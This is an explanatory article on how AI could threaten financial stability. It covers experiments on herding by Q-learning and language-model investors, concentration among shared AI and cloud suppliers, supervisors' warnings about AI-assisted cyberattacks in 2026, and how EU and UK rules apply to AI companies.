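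*SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, an opinion article in Institutional Investor, argues that neural networks should reduce herding, contrary to Gensler's view, because they are idiosyncratic and adapt as they learn. It notes that traditional quantitative funds already use very similar models, and that many of them lost money together in the "quant quake" of August 2007. Those losses do show that herding can happen without modern AI. But in the Bank's experiment, networks with different inner workings still made similar predictions, which counts against the claim that they herd less. Predictions might differ more among funds that train on their own private data.

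### An experiment with AI investors in a fund

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a fund whose investors were all AI systems. This is the most direct test of how AI investors might cause a run. The article appeared in the ECB's Research Bulletin on 21 May 2026, ten days before de Guindos left. One of the four authors works at the ECB, but the article gives their views rather than the bank's.

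Each AI investor had to choose between withdrawing its money and staying. If the fund's investments were bad enough, it would fail whatever the investors did. If the investments were good enough, the fund would survive even if everyone withdrew, so nobody had a reason to leave. Between these extremes, the outcome depended on what the other investors did, so each investor did best by making the same choice as the others, as in a bank run.

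Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. They estimate how much each action pays and adjust the estimate after every attempt. These investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong enough that no investor needed to.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that staying in the fund pays €10 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so it is worth €9 on average, while withdrawing always pays €3. The algorithm starts with the correct estimate of €9 for staying and, after each attempt, moves halfway toward the latest result. One failure of the fund cuts the estimate to €4.50, and a second in a row cuts it to €2.25, less than the €3 from withdrawing. Once the algorithm mostly withdraws, it has few chances to learn that staying pays more on average. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat,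 which burned itself on a hot stove and then avoided even cold ones.

The other investors were large language models. They never withdrew when the fund was strong, but their choices were hard to predict when its strength was in the middle range. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some withdrew while others stayed.

This complicates Gensler's claim. In terms of the ten-fund example, sharing a language model did not raise ρ all the way to 1. The Q-learning investors had no shared adviser, yet they ran together because they had learned the same lesson from bad experiences. Using the same learning method may therefore be as dangerous as using the same model.

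When the researchers gave each language model some private, imperfect information about the fund, the models' expectations also converged and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to such information. Better information could therefore make language models more predictable without making them more diverse. Whether that helps depends on whether they all stay in the fund or all leave it.

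The article cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Trial-and-error learning is common in such trading, so the more worrying result may also be the more relevant one for now. But the simulation has no human managers to overrule the algorithms or regulator to halt trading. The researchers suggest circuit breakers, which pause a market when prices fall too fast.

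### An experiment on following the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, first released in September 2025. They repeated a 2009 experiment, using four language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals. Traders bought or sold an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. Herding here meant ignoring the hint to follow the majority.

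In the basic version, the best strategy was always to follow the hint. People did so 46% of the time and the models 61%. People herded in about 5% of decisions, and the models never did. In a second version, herding was profitable in some situations because the price responded too slowly to informed traders' decisions. The models still never herded, and they followed their hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for people.

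That was sometimes a mistake. In one round the price was 62 after a run of mostly purchases. One model valued the asset at 70 if its hint was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would have sold on a bad hint. But it had left out the earlier purchases. Including them gives values of 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

When Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decisions, the models herded 47% of the time and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would have good reason to give its AI the same guidance, so models may herd more often in a real market than they did in the experiment without it. A Federal Reserve speech in November 2025 said that generative AI in trading could increase financial stability as well as reduce it.

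The larger problem is that Gensler worried about a different kind of herding, in which firms get the same signal to begin with. Hansen and Lee tested whether AI copies other traders, and said monoculture was not their focus. In the second version of their experiment, three of the four models always followed their hint. Following private information protects a market only if the information really is private. If ten funds used those models and bought their hints from one data company, all ten would make the same trade without copying each other.

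Color could also sway the models' decisions, as it can sway people's. When good news was shown in green and bad news in red, 99% of the models' decisions were sensible. Swapping the colors cut that share to 51%, and in a quarter of cases the models bought on bad news and sold on good. Models trained on similar human writing could share such biases and so make the same mistake together. The four models in the main experiment were already old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

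Later work weakens the case for variety as a solution. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a simulated market with six traders and fifty rounds, in which different language models behaved very differently. Some earlier studies had found that AI traders keep prices close to an asset's real value, but according to the paper, this may be because those studies used too few kinds of AI. A mixture of models might be unstable even if a market of identical, sensible traders can look stable.

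*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of seven leading models in simulated bank runs, loan renewal decisions and crowdfunding. Failures occurred across the models. Groups stayed stable when enough agents committed early, before a run could become self-reinforcing. A rule that helped one model sometimes helped another much less. These results support Gensler's view that checking each firm's AI separately isn't enough, although the failures did not depend on every firm using the same model.

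### Whether to wait for more evidence

In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, replied in April 2026.

The FPC had explained in its April 2025 paper why it would monitor AI before acting. Nobody knew how quickly firms would adopt AI or what they would use it for, and the committee wanted to judge whether and when new measures were needed without discouraging useful innovation. It planned to rely on a regular survey of firms, a group of outside experts called the AI Consortium, and information from supervisors and markets.

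Waiting is easier to defend while AI mostly helps with office work than once it makes trading and lending decisions. The experiments also give little basis for a precise rule, since their results conflict on which systems are dangerous. But monitoring works only if firms can describe what they are using, and in the Bank's 2024 survey about half of them said they only partly understood their own AI. The Bank could start a stress test before that improves, by giving the same bad news to the systems that several large firms use and counting how many would sell.

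## Shared AI suppliers and AI-assisted cyberattacks

Banks that make different decisions can still stop working at the same time if they depend on the same supplier. ECB staff and the FSB wrote about this danger in 2024. Concern about cyberattacks grew after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. De Guindos spoke about cyberattacks in his last week in office.

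### What financial firms buy, and why they can't easily switch

The FSB's 2024 report describes how financial firms get specialised chips, cloud services and ready-made models from outside suppliers. Few banks can afford to train a large language model, so most adapt one that a technology company has trained. The model runs in a data centre, often owned by a cloud company, that needs chips from one of a handful of makers. Some companies sell more than one of these products.

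A bank may depend on a supplier without having a contract with it. For example, a bank might buy fraud detection from a small specialist to avoid relying on a big cloud company. If the specialist rents its computers from that same company, a cloud failure will still stop the bank's fraud checks.

In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The market for models was therefore less concentrated than the market for cloud services. Third-party providers supplied about a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.

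Switching is slow because firms build their systems around a particular model. Suppose a bank has 40 applications that use one model, and a team needs two weeks to adapt and test each application with a different model. Four teams would take 20 weeks, which is too long to help in a two-day outage. If many banks tried to switch at once, the rival supplier might not have enough chips to serve them all.

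Like the FPC, the FSB thought free, open models could make the market more competitive, as could cheaper chips and models designed for narrow tasks. A bank that downloads a free model still needs computing hardware to run it, however. The FSB also noted that open models might increase some cyber risks, since attackers can use them too.

### How one failure reaches many banks

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at banks. The outage was an accident rather than an attack, and it was so widespread because the customers had all installed the same product, which updated automatically everywhere at about the same time.

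Sharing a supplier can still make each bank more reliable. Compare ten banks that run their own systems with ten that use one better-run supplier, in an invented example:

| | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each bank is down in a year | 10 | 2 |
| Total hours lost by the ten banks | 100 | 20 |
| Banks down during a typical outage | 1 | 10 |

Every bank has a good reason to choose the shared supplier, and customers lose far fewer hours of service in total when banks use it. But if a bank runs its own system and that system goes down, people can use an account or card from another bank, which they can't do when the shared supplier goes down. A two-hour outage of this kind would be a nuisance, but after two days companies might miss their wage payments and banks might be unable to pay one another.

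Whether an AI failure could do this much damage depends on what the AI is for. In the ECB's May 2024 article, Leitner and colleagues argued that the risk to the whole system depends on how widely firms use AI and how concentrated its suppliers are. The FSB added how critical the service is and how easily a firm can replace it. If every bank in Europe used one model to summarise meetings, its failure would waste a lot of time without threatening financial stability. If the model checked payments for fraud and failed, the banks might have to choose between stopping payments and letting them through unchecked.

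In 2024 the FSB lacked the data to tell which of these descriptions was more accurate, although lenders, insurers and asset managers were already using AI in central parts of their business.

Its report also describes a slower danger from AI tools that write code, which engineers may soon use to maintain the software behind bank accounts, payments and insurance claims. If one tool makes the same mistake in many firms' systems, fixing the tool won't remove the mistake from those systems, and it may be harder to notice than an outage.

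This is partly model risk, the danger that a firm relies on a model that is wrong. A bank can check a traditional credit model by comparing its forecasts with the loans that later went bad. A language model produces text, which is harder to score and can be wrong while sounding certain. Its developer may not reveal what data it was trained on. The FSB said that banks remain responsible for the models they use, even when somebody else built them. That gives banks a reason to be careful, but developers can still withhold their training data.

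### How much AI firms now use

The FSB returned to the lack of data in an October 2025 report on monitoring AI use, which found that most authorities were still at an early stage and lacked common definitions. A supervisor who counts every fraud-detection program as AI will find much more AI use than one who counts only chatbots.

The ECB's November 2026 *Review* had newer figures. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), an article by Weistroffer and colleagues, covers banks, asset managers and the businesses they finance. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, around 6.5 percentage points more than the year before, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In American survey data, finance is among the heavier users of AI, though the surveys differ too much to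 compare directly.

The article also uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude.ai. In August 2025, users handed a task over to the AI in 39% of task-related conversations, up from 27% in January. The figure is a poor guide to banks because it covers only one product, and most of its users presumably don't work in finance. But the increase suggests that people quickly become willing to let AI do a job instead of just helping with it. If the same happens at banks, an outage will be more disruptive because fewer employees will be ready to take over.

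According to Weistroffer and colleagues, firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different purposes. Firms are also exposed through their customers. A bank that uses no AI could still lose money if an outage, or competition from AI, hurts the companies it lends to.

A supplier could also fail because it runs out of money. Many AI companies are borrowing heavily, and a bankruptcy could disrupt operations at banks that rely on the company's model, as well as hurt its investors.

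### The warnings after Mythos

In its 2024 report, the FSB expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging, because less skilled people would be able to carry them out. It thought defenders would benefit as well. Most of the central bank cybersecurity experts in one survey expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks. But the FSB warned that attackers might gain more at first, since they don't have to test new tools carefully or obey rules.

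Mythos made the issue urgent. *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks* (Cygnus, 2026) reports that Frank Elderson, an ECB Executive Board member who helps lead its banking supervision, told euro area banks in May 2026 to strengthen their defences and fix software flaws faster. De Guindos later said, on 27 and 31 May, that both banks and the ECB should invest more in cybersecurity.

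Elderson and de Guindos gave similar advice, but Elderson was addressing banks he supervises, which could expect inspectors to ask what they had done. De Guindos had no such power over banks' computer systems. His remark about the ECB is still important because the central bank runs payment systems that commercial banks depend on. If those systems stopped, even a bank with perfect defences would have trouble making payments.

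A bank is exposed if attackers can exploit a software flaw before the bank installs the fix. Suppose a software company reveals a flaw and publishes a fix on 1 June, and a bank needs 30 days to test and install it. If attackers take 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the bank is protected in time. If AI cuts that to 5 days, the bank is exposed for 25 days. Every other bank that uses the same software and takes as long to test and install the fix is exposed too.

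The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors the whole financial system, issued a formal warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks in July. It feared that simultaneous incidents would become more likely because there would be less time to repair flaws, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It called advanced AI models a source of systemic risk and wanted operators and authorities to make sure the main payment and settlement systems were protected, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

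Installing every fix immediately would risk outages like the one the CrowdStrike update caused. Banks test software changes to avoid breaking their own systems, and regulators require them to. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note published with the warning, acknowledges that these procedures keep systems stable but can also slow down defences. Regulators who want faster fixes may have to accept a few more accidental outages.

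On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises and gave them until 31 October to submit AI cyber defence plans. The letter said that recent developments had "potentially profound implications" for the security of banks' systems, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. Other supervisors, including Germany's BaFin, were also acting, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

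Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England took a broader view in *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She discussed how AI agents were changing markets and payments as well as cyber risk, and wanted central banks to cooperate internationally so that "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability".

ECB President Lagarde was more willing than de Guindos to single out one risk. By November she was calling AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). In his speech of 16 November, ECB Vice-President Vujčić said that both the hacking abilities of AI models and banks' reliance on a few technology companies could have systemic effects, according to trend's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden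 Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

### Whether attackers have the advantage

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), an article by Wendelborn and three ECB colleagues, also appeared on 16 November. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), they argued that attackers would probably have the advantage, at least in the near term. Cheap AI agents make attacks less expensive, while banks must pay for the best models, follow rules on using them and wait for internal approval.

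Restricting access to dangerous models seems to give defenders only a little extra time. Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos, but four months after its release Chinese models performed just as well on the simpler cybersecurity tests. Many of those models are cheap, and anyone can download and modify them. Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests, so the restrictions may have been more useful against the most sophisticated attacks than against routine ones.

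Access restrictions also put defenders at a disadvantage. Euro area banks had no access to some restricted versions of the most capable models, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026). A bank without access can't use the model to look for flaws in its own software before an attacker with a similar model does. The ESRB also saw a political risk, because the leading developers are outside the EU and a foreign government might one day influence who gets access.

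The large technology companies that supply banks may have early access to the best models and the staff to use them, which would let them protect their customers better than a medium-sized bank could protect itself. A regulator who pushed banks to leave these suppliers might therefore reduce the damage from one large failure but cause many small ones.

The evidence on actual attacks is less alarming than the warnings. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), Wendelborn and colleagues found that:

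- about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a third-party provider;
- malicious acts caused a relatively small share of the major incidents, most of which had limited effects;
- no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system.

The data on the causes of major incidents run from early 2025 to September 2026, so they include only a few months after the release of Mythos and hardly any time after the Chinese models caught up. They describe that period well but are a weak guide to 2027. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how much damage the worst one could do, because a failure at a big cloud company would count as one incident however much damage it did.

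The article also uses a separate database of publicly reported attacks that had a political side or involved critical infrastructure. This database leaves out many ransomware attacks. Its compilers widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase.

There is stronger evidence that banks are badly prepared. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These findings support the advice de Guindos and Elderson gave in May, regardless of any forecast about AI, because ordinary attackers can exploit the same weaknesses.

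### What regulators can demand of an AI company

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, mainly regulates financial firms. They have to manage their technology risks, report major incidents, keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave an important supplier. An AI company that wants banks as customers therefore has to accept certain contract terms, even if no regulator contacts it.

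EU authorities can also designate a technology company as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them European units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models as well as computing power. Under the UK's regime for critical third parties, the Treasury decides which companies to designate. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

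| | DORA (EU) | Critical third parties (UK) | FSB practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI companies come under direct oversight | Those that EU authorities designate | Those that the Treasury designates | None |
| What regulators can demand | Information and inspections | Information, resilience tests and incident reports | Nothing |
| Can they order changes? | No, they make recommendations | Yes, they can give binding directions | No |
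| Last resort | Tell banks to stop using the service | Restrict or ban sales to financial firms | None |

Regulators in both places would find it hard to use their last resort, which is to order banks to leave a supplier. If half the banks in a country depend on that supplier, the order could cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. The threat is credible only if the banks have an alternative, so their exit plans are more important than they look.

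The FSB published a toolkit in 2023 to help firms and authorities judge which outside services are critical, and in 2026 it consulted on sound practices for AI. Such practices are voluntary, but they can be used across many countries. This helps because an AI company in California may sell to banks in dozens of countries, and regulators are more likely to get information from it if they all ask for the same things in the same form.

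All three treat AI companies as suppliers to finance, so they are much less useful against attackers who use AI. A developer whose model no bank has bought is outside both the EU and UK supplier regimes, even if criminals use that model to attack banks. The measures are also much less useful against models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

To prepare for an attack that succeeds, Wendelborn and colleagues called for joint contingency plans and regular tests involving banks, AI developers, cybersecurity companies and public authorities. They also wanted authorities to map which suppliers banks have in common. They suggested that people keep enough cash at home in case electronic payments fail.
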